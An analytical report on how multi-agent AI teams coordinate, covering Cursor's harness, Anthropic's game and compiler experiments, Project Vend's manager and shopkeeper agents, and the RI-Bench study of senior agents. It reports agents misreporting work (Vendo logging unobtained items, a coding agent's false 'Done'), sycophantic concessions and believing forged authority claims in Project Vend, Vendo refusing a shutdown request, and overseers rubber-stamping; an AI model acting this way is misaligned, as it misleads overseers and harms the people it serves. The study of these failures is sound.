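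Cursor changed its mind about merge conflicts as well. In January it had said workers could handle them, but by July it had found that they tended either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own. The new system gives each conflict to a neutral agent and uses several reviewers that see different parts of the record. This restores some of the integrator's work without making everything pass through one agent. Cursor suspects that the reviewers contributed a lot to code quality, but it changed many things at once and didn't measure their effect separately.

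Using different models for different roles mainly saved money. A team that used GPT-5.5 throughout cost $10,565, while one with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. Both teams eventually passed every test.

### Anthropic's fantasy games

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested teams in which every agent ran on the same model. Each team had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic varied the model, the number of agents and the instructions.

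The basic instructions were to form teams and work together. A second version specified which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In a third, Anthropic named one agent CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. These prompts "did not make much difference". All three produced bad games, with confusing interfaces, steep learning curves and a pace unsuited to human players.

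This is weaker evidence against having a lead than it appears, because if every game is bad, the games' quality can't show whether the CEO helped a little. Anthropic also publishes a more sensitive measure, the share of pull requests that agents merged into the main code, but it averages the results over all three sets of instructions, which could hide a modest benefit from the CEO.

The choice of model made a much clearer difference:

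| Models | Share of pull requests merged | How much agents worked on the same files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Low, and fell steeply as teams grew from 10 agents to 80 | They shared files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | High | Hardly at all, because the typical agent kept to its own files |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | High | More than the other models that merged most of their work |

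In the 80-agent teams, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests (about 11 each) and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980 (about 12 each), but few were closed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided these conflicts mostly by working on separate files. That keeps the merge rate high, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for making sure the files combine into a good game.

Teams without a lead can do well when each agent's work doesn't depend on the others'. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents coordinated through a forum and reviewed each other's findings. The Mythos Preview team found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that each searched an assigned area alone. The team used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of its findings were outside the areas assigned to the lone agents. Within those areas, the two methods cost about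 the same per flaw.

### Copies that choose the same name

In an early version of the game experiment, agents running on the same model all started at once, and 18 out of 30 created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". A branch is a separate line of work within a repository, identified by its name. If several agents send work to a branch with the same name, they may get errors or mix unrelated changes.

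Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their model, surrounding software and context, so agents for which all three are similar tend to act alike even when they have many options. In a writing workshop, multiple agents in multiple runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested the name. When Anthropic asked a team to have each member build something impressive, more than half chose either a compiler that can compile itself or a ray tracer, a program that simulates light to draw images. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

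One of the simplest ways a lead can break this pattern is to give agents different assignments. If one worker handles combat and another handles the map, their contexts will differ, and so will most of their choices. A lead running on the same model as its workers helps less with mistakes they all tend to make, since those mistakes may seem just as plausible to it. Several planners running on one model can also duplicate each other, which may be part of what happened in Cursor's Grok run.

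However, software can prevent much of this duplication without a lead. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) gave coding agents a shared log of who was doing what. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and useful work more than tripled. Every agent ended up with the same copy of the log, with no entries lost, whereas a file-based tracker lost entries when agents wrote at the same time. Cursor's first team may therefore have failed partly because its shared file worked badly, as well as because it had no lead.

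### When only one agent has the important fact

Agents can also fail to pool what they know. Anthropic tested this with hidden-profile tasks, which psychologists designed to study human groups. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All of them know the same three strengths of candidate A and the same one of candidate B, and each also knows one strength of B that the others don't. Each agent therefore knows three strengths of A and two of B, but together they know five strengths of B, which makes B the better choice.

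In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed choices about hiring, investment or buying property, then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 picked the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty lay in sharing and weighing the facts.

Human groups have the same difficulty. Across 65 studies summarized in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), groups discussed information their members shared far more than information only one member had, and they solved these problems much less often than groups whose members had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) describes how discussion makes this worse, because people are more likely to mention and repeat what several of them already know.

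A lead that depends on reports could be misled in the same way. If four workers each return only a recommendation, the lead gets four votes for candidate A and no reason to suspect that anything is missing. If they return the facts they found, the lead is in nearly the same position as the single agent that was almost always right. This is another reason to ask workers for their evidence, though it is an inference, because Anthropic's groups had no lead. The test doesn't distinguish facts that an agent never mentioned from facts that the group heard and ignored, and better reports would fix only the first problem.

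### Sixteen agents and one kernel bug

Anthropic had tried a team without a lead in February 2026, on a project with much clearer goals. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent chose its own task, usually the next most obvious one, and chose another when it finished.

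These agents also used locks, but without Cursor's bottleneck. To claim a task, an agent created a small text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that tracked their changes, forced the second to choose another. Each task had its own lock, instead of one lock for the entire list, so agents that wanted different tasks didn't have to wait for each other.

This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could fix a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was a single huge task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

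Carlini, who works at Anthropic, solved this by changing the test. The new version used GCC, a compiler known to work, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and used the agents' compiler only for the rest. If the kernel ran, the bug wasn't in the files compiled by the agents' compiler. If it failed, the test could switch some of those files to GCC to narrow down the cause. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

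The test divided the work among the agents, so none of them had to plan the division. A lead agent would have had to realize that the kernel could be divided this way, which is much harder than handing out a list of failing tests. But the team did have a lead in a broader sense, because Carlini wrote the tests, noticed when the agents were stuck, and gave some of them special jobs, such as removing duplicated code.

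After two weeks and just under $20,000, the compiler had about 100,000 lines. It could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. However, its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off, and the compiler relied on GCC for one step of starting Linux on x86 processors. Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quotes in *The Claude C Compiler*.

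Newer models have done larger jobs. A prerelease version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, in another programming language, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Sixty-four instances wrote over a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000.

### Why a hierarchy helped Cursor but not the game teams

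Cursor built its hierarchy into the harness. Planners created the tasks, each worker had one task to finish, and the system sent the worker's report to the right planner. In Anthropic's game teams, the CEO's authority came from a prompt. The other agents had instructions to follow the CEO, but Anthropic describes no tool or permission that only the CEO had.

A controlled experiment supports the idea that simply calling an agent the coordinator does little. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) gave small programming tasks to teams of up to 16 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some runs, they told one agent that it was the coordinator. Messages didn't concentrate around that agent, and success didn't reliably improve. On a task where two agents had contradictory rules, teams of four succeeded in 8 out of 10 runs with a coordinator and 12 out of 20 without one, but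 this difference could easily be due to chance. The agents had also been reading the hidden tests. When Destefanis and Aste repeated the main comparisons without access to those tests, teams of eight did equally well with and without a coordinator. However, only the coordinator knew about its role, so it had a weaker form of leadership than Anthropic's CEO did.

Another of their tasks, an eight-step invoice calculation, shows what an effective lead could contribute. Teams of two or four agents completed it in nine runs out of ten. With eight agents, one for each step, all ten runs failed over whether to round the figures at each step or once at the end. The teams discussed rounding in every run but never agreed, because neither of the two agents involved was responsible for the decision. Cursor later closed this gap by making planners settle design questions before they delegated.

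But a lead doesn't necessarily need special powers. When Paliskara and colleagues added one to their teams of Claude agents sharing a computing budget, it helped whether it controlled the jobs or could only give advice. The best results came from also telling the lead to rank jobs by value. In a related test, agents had to merge as many valuable fixes as they could before a deadline. A lead with a priority list brought the teams to 97% of the best possible result, but Opus 5 agents given the list did about as well without a lead. So a prompt that includes priorities can be enough. Each agent in these teams served a different user, which may make a lead more useful than when all the agents have the same goal.

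Enforcing a structure in software doesn't guarantee that it helps, either. Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, had teams of agents build ten web applications under ten structures. On a messaging application, DeepSeek V4 Pro's best score was 90 out of 100 when agents passed the work along a fixed pipeline, but 43 when they reviewed each other's changes as open-source developers do. Across all the projects, pipelines did best and close oversight by a project manager lowered the scores. On the messaging application, however, the project manager structure beat the pipeline with three of the five models.

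The choice of models probably explains less. Cursor relied on GPT-5.2 for its browser while Anthropic used only Claude models, and the merge rates show that model generation matters. But Cursor's new system also worked well with one model in every role, so a hierarchy can work without mixing models.

The task matters at least as much as the harness. A browser has detailed public standards that planners can divide by topic, and agents can compare the pages it renders with reference images. A fantasy game has no such standard, so someone has to invent the world and the rules, and each decision about them affects everyone else's work. A CEO with no clear idea of what makes a game good may assign many tasks without improving the game.

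Neither company reports giving the same models the same task with no lead, with a lead in name only, and with a lead built into the harness, a comparison that would separate these explanations. Cursor also based its case against equal agents on the models it had around the end of 2025. Claude Sonnet 5 agents have since been able to share files and still merge most of their work, so a team of equals might now do considerably better than Cursor's did.

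## Project Vend: a manager agent supervising a shopkeeper agent

The CEO agent in Anthropic's game teams had little more than a title. Project Vend, a small shop that Anthropic and the AI evaluation company Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office, provides more evidence about what a manager agent contributes. The shop's manager agent had to approve financial decisions, and Anthropic counted how often it approved them.

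In phase one, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 named Claudius ran the shop alone, using a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts and free items. When an employee questioned giving a staff discount when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made Claudius too willing to agree. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same tendency across the company's agents, none of which had made a meaningful profit despite regular intervention by staff.

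### Who did what in phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published on December 18, 2025, describes the second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. Its new manager, Seymour Cash, ran on the same underlying model. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts and hats. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's diagram of the setup shows Seymour at the top, communicating over Slack with the other two agents and with Anthropic's staff, who were also the customers.

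Andon Labs also split Claudius into parallel branches, each with a context for its own conversation and some memory shared with the others. Axel Backlund, one of the company's two founders, explains in the Latent Space podcast interview *Reality* that a single agent gave customers poor service when it had to jump between ten Slack conversations.

Seymour set targets and ruled on requests, whereas the leads in earlier sections divide a task and assign the parts. Most of Claudius's work came from customers. Seymour had a tool for "objectives and key results", a method many companies use to set goals and measure progress, and could use it to tell Claudius to sell 100 items in a week or to make no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back through a Slack channel for the agents, where the two also discussed strategy.

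One of Seymour's messages requires CEO approval for all financial decisions and a margin of at least 50% on every price. It also reports sales of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and gives the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when it was actually $12,350.80. The $63.55 error is harmless in a shop this size, but tracking the figures was a large part of Seymour's job.

Anthropic doesn't describe any software that stopped Claudius from granting a discount without approval. The rule seems to have relied on Claudius to request approval. The control on purchases was stronger, because Claudius couldn't pay suppliers and had to go to a person every time.

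### Fewer discounts, more refunds

Lukas Petersson, the other founder, told Latent Space that Andon Labs added a CEO, Seymour, because Claudius wasn't prioritizing the shop's finances. If a customer asked for something free, the helpful answer was yes, so Andon Labs very forcefully instructed Seymour to put profit first.

The results after Seymour's arrival were mixed:

| Type of leniency | Change in number |
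|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Refunds and credits can cost much more than discounts. Suppose the shop buys an item for $10 and sells it for $20, which just meets the 50% margin rule. A 20% discount costs the shop $4 and still leaves a profit of $6. A full refund costs $20, which cancels the savings from refusing five such discounts. If the customer keeps the item, the shop loses $10 on the sale.

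Whether the shop gained overall depends on how much it was losing in each way before Seymour arrived, which Anthropic doesn't report. If *D*, *G*, *R* and *C* are the earlier monthly costs of discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits, and the average cost of each stays the same, then

change in monthly cost = 2*R* + *C* − 0.8*D* − 0.5*G*

Here are two made-up shops that each start by losing $1,000 a month:

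| Monthly cost | Shop A before | Shop A after | Shop B before | Shop B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $400 | $80 | $700 | $140 |
| Giveaways | $200 | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Refunds | $200 | $600 | $50 | $150 |
| Credits | $200 | $400 | $50 | $100 |
| Total | $1,000 | $1,180 | $1,000 | $490 |

The same percentages leave shop A worse off and cut shop B's losses in half.

Anthropic says the refunds and credits took the place of discounts. Seymour's rules may have encouraged this, because selling an item at full price and refunding the customer later doesn't break a rule about minimum prices.

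Some of the extra refunds may have been perfectly proper, though. In phase two Claudius could send customers a payment link and collect the money before it ordered anything. If the order then fell through, it owed the customer a refund, whereas a customer who hadn't paid yet would have had nothing to get back. Anthropic also added a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London during this period, and more sales normally bring more refunds. (They would also make the drop in discounts more impressive, since the number fell while there were more chances to give them.)

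### What an 89% approval rate leaves open

Seymour denied over one hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, so it approved about 89% of these requests.

This looks like rubber-stamping, but as with the two hypothetical leads that each approved 89% of their work, the rate alone can't settle it. The missing number is how many requests deserved a refusal. The table takes 900 requests and 100 denials as round numbers and shows the best Seymour could have done:

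| Requests that deserved refusal | Most that Seymour could have caught | Fewest it wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 (100%) | 0 |
| 100 | 100 (100%) | 0 |
| 300 | 100 (33%) | 200 |
| 600 | 100 (17%) | 500 |

If only 100 requests were unreasonable, Seymour could have caught them all. If 600 were unreasonable, it let through at least 500. In every row, it could also have done much worse by denying reasonable requests instead.

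The lower rows seem more likely. Anthropic's employees haggled with Claudius partly for fun, so many of their requests probably had little merit. Backlund also says that Seymour tended to give in. Seymour began as a tough CEO who watched the margins, but when Claudius replied that a customer was in a difficult situation and ought to get a discount, Seymour would agree to make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agreed on whatever they were discussing. However, Backlund is describing this from memory and gives no count of how often it happened.

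The 900 or so requests include only those Claudius chose to pass on to Seymour. If Claudius turned down the most brazen customers itself, the rest may have been fairly reasonable and a high approval rate would be correct. If it granted some favours without asking, those favours don't appear in Seymour's record. When Claudius did ask, its tendency to please customers often led it to argue their case, so Seymour may have seen weak requests presented as favourably as possible.

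Anthropic probably has most of the data needed to find out. It could take a random sample of the requests, with the customer's original messages and the order history, and have people judge each one against a written policy without seeing what Seymour decided. Comparing their judgments with Seymour's would give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Staff could also mix genuine requests with planted ones that have a known answer, such as a refund claim for an order that had arrived. Anthropic would also need to check what happened after each denial, since a refusal achieves little if Claudius ignores it or the customer gets the same money back as store credit.

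Even if Seymour, the manager agent, judged individual requests well, that wouldn't prove that the shop earned more with a manager. To test this, Anthropic would have to run the shop with and without Seymour in alternate weeks, or assign a manager to only some of its machines.

### Other reasons the shop did better

The shop's results did improve in phase two, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. But Anthropic changed a great deal else at around the same time, and it kept adjusting the set-up throughout:

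| Change | How it could have helped without a CEO |
|---|---|
| Newer models | Better judgement in general |
| Inventory system that always shows what Claudius paid for an item | Fewer accidental sales at a loss |
| Web browser and better search | Cheaper suppliers and more accurate prices |
| System for tracking customers and orders | Fewer forgotten or muddled orders |
| Payment links | Customers pay before Claudius orders |
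| Required check of price and delivery time | Higher and more realistic first quotes |
| Stronger prompts | Fewer unwise discounts |
| Customers losing interest in haggling | Fewer requests to refuse |

Anthropic lists requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times among the changes that mattered most, and says it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters". In phase one, Claudius would respond to a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, its instructions told it to research both before answering. Prices went up and waits got longer, but Claudius could keep more of its promises.

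The check had an advantage over Seymour's approvals because it came earlier. By the time Seymour considered a discount, the customer often already had a quote and perhaps a complaint about it. A realistic first quote gives customers less to complain about, which prevents some of those requests. The check also dealt with definite facts, the item's cost and delivery date, whereas Seymour had to decide whether a customer's story deserved sympathy.

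The decline in haggling probably matters most for interpreting the 80% fall in discounts. Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. If half as many people ask for a discount, the number of discounts should fall by about half even without a manager.

Anthropic says that the shop's profits "may have been in spite of the CEO", Seymour, and that pressure from above wasn't much help and might have been a hindrance. It seems right that there is no clear sign Seymour helped. The stronger claim, that Seymour cost the shop money, is true only if the refunds and credits outweighed the savings on discounts, and the published percentages don't establish that. Anthropic has seen the accounts, though, so its opinion deserves some weight.

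### The same model as manager and employee

Anthropic attributes Seymour's performance mainly to the underlying model. Seymour shared many of Claudius's "deficiencies and blind spots", so a hard-luck story that persuaded Claudius would probably persuade Seymour too.

Petersson's slightly different theory is that both agents are helpful assistants underneath, however strongly the prompt tells them to act like capitalists. After they talk to each other for a few hours, their context windows contain mostly each other's messages, and they drift back to their underlying character.

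The two explanations overlap, but they suggest different fixes. If the problem is in the model, the manager should run on a different one. If the problem comes partly from the long conversation, a manager on the same model could do better by judging each request in a fresh context, with the order history but without an ongoing chat with the employee it supervises. Anthropic fixed several of Seymour's problems with firmer prompts and no change of model, which gives some support to the second fix. Anthropic gives no figures on how often the two agents made the same mistake.

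Clothius was a more successful addition. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the two roles were clearly separate. Clothius had its own tools for placing images on products and ordering them, Claudius could concentrate on food and drink, and neither had to persuade the other. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit, although it sold hats with the shop's logo very cheaply for reasons Anthropic doesn't understand. Its most popular custom item was a branded stress ball. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought for adding logos.

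Clothius, the agent that took over part of Claudius's work, did better than the agent that supervised Claudius. Its job was much easier to define, since designing a T-shirt has a recognizable end point, unlike making Claudius more disciplined. Clothius also had other advantages, including strong demand for merchandise.

### Overnight talk of "eternal transcendence"

Andon Labs' staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had been talking to each other all night. In one exchange, Seymour sent a message headed "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE", celebrating that the business had gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius replied that this recognition was the absolute pinnacle of achievement and issued its own ultimate final confirmation.

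Petersson told Latent Space that the agents' religious and existential talk was common enough to form its own group when Andon Labs sorted their messages by meaning. Anthropic had seen something similar before, which its system card for the Claude 4 models calls a "spiritual bliss attractor state".

The reporting channel was supposed to let Seymour see how the shop was doing, but overnight the two agents mostly used it to agree with each other. No new sales figures or complaints seem to have interrupted them, and the set-up gave them no signal that a conversation was over. A human manager would stop replying to repeated congratulations, but an agent normally answers any message it gets. Firmer prompts eventually stopped most of the rambling. Reports at fixed times, with sales figures that the harness takes directly from the till, would have removed much of the opportunity for it.

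### The onion contract

A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent saw a problem. Seymour called the price lock "brilliant" and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, halfway between the $0.50 and $0.80 it had found from a supplier. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price was above $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop.

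Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Seymour cancelled the plan and apologized for the "initial overreach".

Few human shopkeepers would know about the Onion Futures Act, so missing it is forgivable. But the contract was also bad business. The shop would never own onions or charge a fee, so it would only be betting on the price. At $1.00 a pound it would owe $140 (400 × $0.35), and at $0.50 it would collect $60. An agent instructed to put profit first, with its own rule about 50% margins, might have checked what the shop stood to earn.

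At this point Seymour was replying to the engineer directly and writing the terms itself rather than really supervising, so no agent was left to review the terms. The check came from an employee who happened to see the conversation.

The approval rule also failed when an employee reported thefts from the fridge. Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Claudius mentioned the need for CEO approval only after another person objected that it had no authority to hire anyone.

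### Who the shopkeeper believed was in charge

A manager's refusals have little effect if customers can convince the shopkeeper agent that someone else is the manager. This happened before Seymour started, when Claudius held a staff vote to name the new CEO agent. Claudius accepted one person's unsupported claim that a whole part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg". Petersson recalls another voter persuading it that every Apple employee backed a different name, which added 164,000 votes. Claudius finally announced that an employee named Mihir was the actual CEO, and the people running the experiment had to take the job back for Seymour.

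Anthropic's staff eventually lost interest in trying to break the shop, so the company handed Claudius over to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. They tested both the phase-one and phase-two set-ups in an office that Anthropic didn't control, and found creative ways to get things free. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the combined losses from offices and newsrooms at more than $1,000.

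Running both versions in the same newsroom is a fairer comparison than any in Anthropic's office, but it still wouldn't isolate the manager's effect, because the second version also had newer models and better tools. If the second version lost less money, the manager, the models or the tools could be the reason, and if it lost just as much, a useful manager could have been offsetting a weakness elsewhere.

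### Newer models in the same shop

Backlund told Latent Space that the CEO hadn't worked with the earlier models, but that by mid-2026, with the latest Sonnet model, the two agents had divided the work between them quite well. Seymour handled new projects, such as a plan to sell a mystery box, while Claudius dealt with everyday requests. Claudius had also become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so it needed less restraint from a manager.

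This is good for the shop, but we can learn little about oversight from it, because Seymour improved mostly by becoming more like Clothius, an agent with its own work to do.

Seymour had trouble controlling Claudius even when it tried. The agents could now buy things from Amazon through a web browser. During one purchase, Seymour told Claudius not to buy the item because Seymour would handle the order. Claudius had already started the checkout and hadn't read the message. It completed the purchase and cheerfully reported this just below Seymour's instruction. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its instructions, and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

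Claudius hadn't seen the order this time, so it hadn't disobeyed. Seymour apparently couldn't tell from the channel whether Claudius had ignored the order or missed it, and threatening someone's job doesn't help when a message arrives too late. A control in the harness would have worked, such as letting only one agent at a time use the payment card. Phase two had a similar control when only people could pay for purchases.

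People oversaw these agents fairly loosely. Backlund said that Andon Labs skims the Slack messages, occasionally has models go through them, and is probably missing some things. The company had also explored ways of organizing agents "too little", in Backlund's words, so even the people who ran Seymour relied mostly on intuition to judge when a CEO agent is worth having.

### A store, a café and a forged letter

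Andon Labs later opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes each business as having a lead agent that acts as a kind of CEO over sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. This is closer to the usual lead-and-worker arrangement than Project Vend was, because each sub-agent has a distinct job. The agents also choose the people who do the physical work, although Andon Labs legally employs the two people who work at Andon Market.

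Petersson said that humans probably couldn't run a vending machine, the simplest of these businesses, much better than the agents. The store and the café were messier because they involved contractors, baristas and city regulators. These accounts don't include figures on how often a lead caught a sub-agent's mistake.

In a live test in 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune asked a single agent named Vendo to obtain supplies for a conference and tried to trick it. Lichtenberg's account mentions no manager agent. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana. It also rejected a letter that one editor had used Claude to forge on hotel letterhead, which named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as official. This is an improvement on Claudius, which had accepted thousands of imaginary votes on someone's word, at least against one forgery.

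Vendo also refused when a Fortune employee asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a human. Whether that was right depends on whether the employee had the authority to ask. An agent that trusts nobody's claims about authority is hard to fool, but its actual owners need a way to prove who they are.

Vendo's record-keeping was much worse. With dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as obtained when it hadn't got them. It then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived just in time. According to Petersson, Vendo does well on a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

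Dividing the requests among sub-agents might have prevented this, as splitting Claudius into branches was meant to. But a manager relying on Vendo's notes would have had no reason to step in.

### Pion and the fifteen businesses

Darth Sahara reported on September 17, 2026, in *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*, that Andon Labs had launched Pion, a platform on which agents run businesses over long periods. The company had developed Pion internally for more than a year and already used it to run the vending machines, the store, the café and some radio stations. A user sets the general direction, and an agent called Andonos monitors the other agents' work and keeps them on course. The agents have a terminal, email, a phone, a browser and access to banking.

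The user gets updates through Andonos and doesn't have to deal with the other agents, but can step in at any level. This makes the user as dependent on Andonos as Seymour was on Claudius.

Andon Labs acknowledged that its agents still made mistakes and that the projects running on Pion were losing money. This is hard to reconcile with Petersson's optimism in June about vending machines, unless the vending business was profitable and other projects lost more than it made.

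The company's newest test is no more flattering. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on December 5, models invent businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, three models each started five businesses on Pion, with $1,000 per business, no human help and the option of starting sub-agents. All fifteen lost money:

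| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The losses aren't surprising, because seventy-seven hours is a very short time to find customers for a new business. The ranking is also a poor guide to management. GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, partly because it spent only $65 per business on advertising, while Claude Fable 5.2 made nearly all the sales and lost more than twice as much. All fifteen businesses could use sub-agents, so there is no comparison group without them, and sales and losses don't show whether a lead checked what its sub-agents told it.

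## Whether senior agents weigh, check and pass on subordinates' reports

Anthropic's figures don't include how many of Claudius's requests deserved a refusal, so they can't show how well Seymour Cash judged them. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, avoid this problem by controlling what the subordinates say. They give a senior agent a set of reports, change one property of them, and see how the agent's decision changes. Their benchmark, RI-Bench, is named after "role integrity", which means carrying out the duties of a role when using subordinates' material.

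### Why a correct answer doesn't show judgement

Suppose three of four reviewers recommend accepting a research paper, and the paper is good. A chair that weighs each argument against the paper itself will accept it, and so will a chair that only counts votes. Either could write a fluent explanation citing the reviews, so the explanation doesn't show which one used judgement.

A chair who counts reviews can be told apart from one who weighs them only when the two methods lead to different decisions. Xie and colleagues therefore keep the paper the same and rearrange the reviews so that most support one decision and the most specific one supports the other. If the chair's decision usually changes when the reviews do, the reviews are probably the cause.

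### Three settings from real institutions

| Setting | Senior agent | Subordinate material | What changes | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | An area chair, then a program chair, at the machine learning conference ICLR | Four reviews of a paper | Which side has the majority, and which side is specific | Following a generic majority against ICLR's real decision |
| Court | A judge in a US Supreme Court case | Both sides' oral arguments | Which side's argument contains a false fact | Stating the false fact as true |
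| Parliament | The chair of a UK select committee, writing an inquiry report | Witnesses' written evidence | Two witnesses' claims each gain two limitations | Citing a claim without either limitation |

The cases are real, with 118 papers in the main peer-review test, 120 court cases and 120 inquiries. The subordinates are fixed texts rather than running agents. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the reviews, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the false facts and the limitations. Eight models took the senior roles across 12,392 episodes, and the same model apparently played both chairs. The senior agents could read and search all the files, and in the median episode they opened every one, so most failures weren't simply due to unopened files.

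Each model worked under two prompts. The plain prompt gave only the role and the task. The other added a short list of duties, such as weighing reviewers' arguments by the quality of their evidence instead of counting votes.

### A false fact the judge could check

Most of the planted errors in the court cases misstate what the lower court decided or how the case reached the Supreme Court. The judges had the correct record and adopted the error in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). Three models (GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) produced 81 of those 111 rulings.

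However, the judges seldom pointed out the error. Under the plain prompt, 86% of rulings stated the correct fact without mentioning that a lawyer had got it wrong, and 9% named the error and rejected it. Claude Opus 5 named and rejected the error in 53% of its rulings. The experiment can't rule out that some judges remembered the case from training instead of checking the record.

Workers' reports are often harder to check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done." It had sent the code to the wrong branch, so the code never reached the user's pull request. The test results were genuine, so a lead that checked only those would have accepted the work. Such gaps are common. In the document reviews by Smyth and colleagues, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9%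 of runs.

Sometimes a lead has no record to consult and can only compare its sources. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, using overlapping reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy on the routing task, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

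### When most of the reviews are vague

In the main peer-review test, each paper has two sets of reviews. In the control set, three specific reviews support ICLR's real decision and one generic review opposes it. In the adversarial set, three generic reviews oppose the real decision and one specific review supports it, so a paper that ICLR accepted might get scores of 3, 3 and 2 from reviewers whose comments could apply to almost any paper.

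Under the plain prompt, the final decision followed the generic majority in 457 of 944 cases (48%). But a model that considers an accepted paper weak will agree with three vague negative reviews even if they don't influence it. Xie and colleagues therefore also gave each model the paper without reviews, and the models disagreed with ICLR's decision 31% of the time.

| Model | Followed the generic majority | Made the same decision from the paper alone | Difference (points) |
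|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 21% | +17 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 29% | +14 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 40% | +8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | +14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 35% | +16 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 42% | +24 |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 25% | +47 |
| All eight | 48% | 31% | +17 |

(Xie and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding.)

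The reviews therefore moved decisions towards the majority by 17 points on average, much less than the 48% suggests. Claude Opus 5's 20% is no evidence that it counted votes, but GLM-5.3 sided with the majority nearly three times as often as expected from its own reading of the papers.

The 17 points are a net effect, because the paper-only version also leaves out the specific dissenting review and the authors' reply, which may have moved some decisions the other way. The majority's own influence could therefore be larger than 17 points, and Opus 5's zero could reflect two opposing influences that cancel out.

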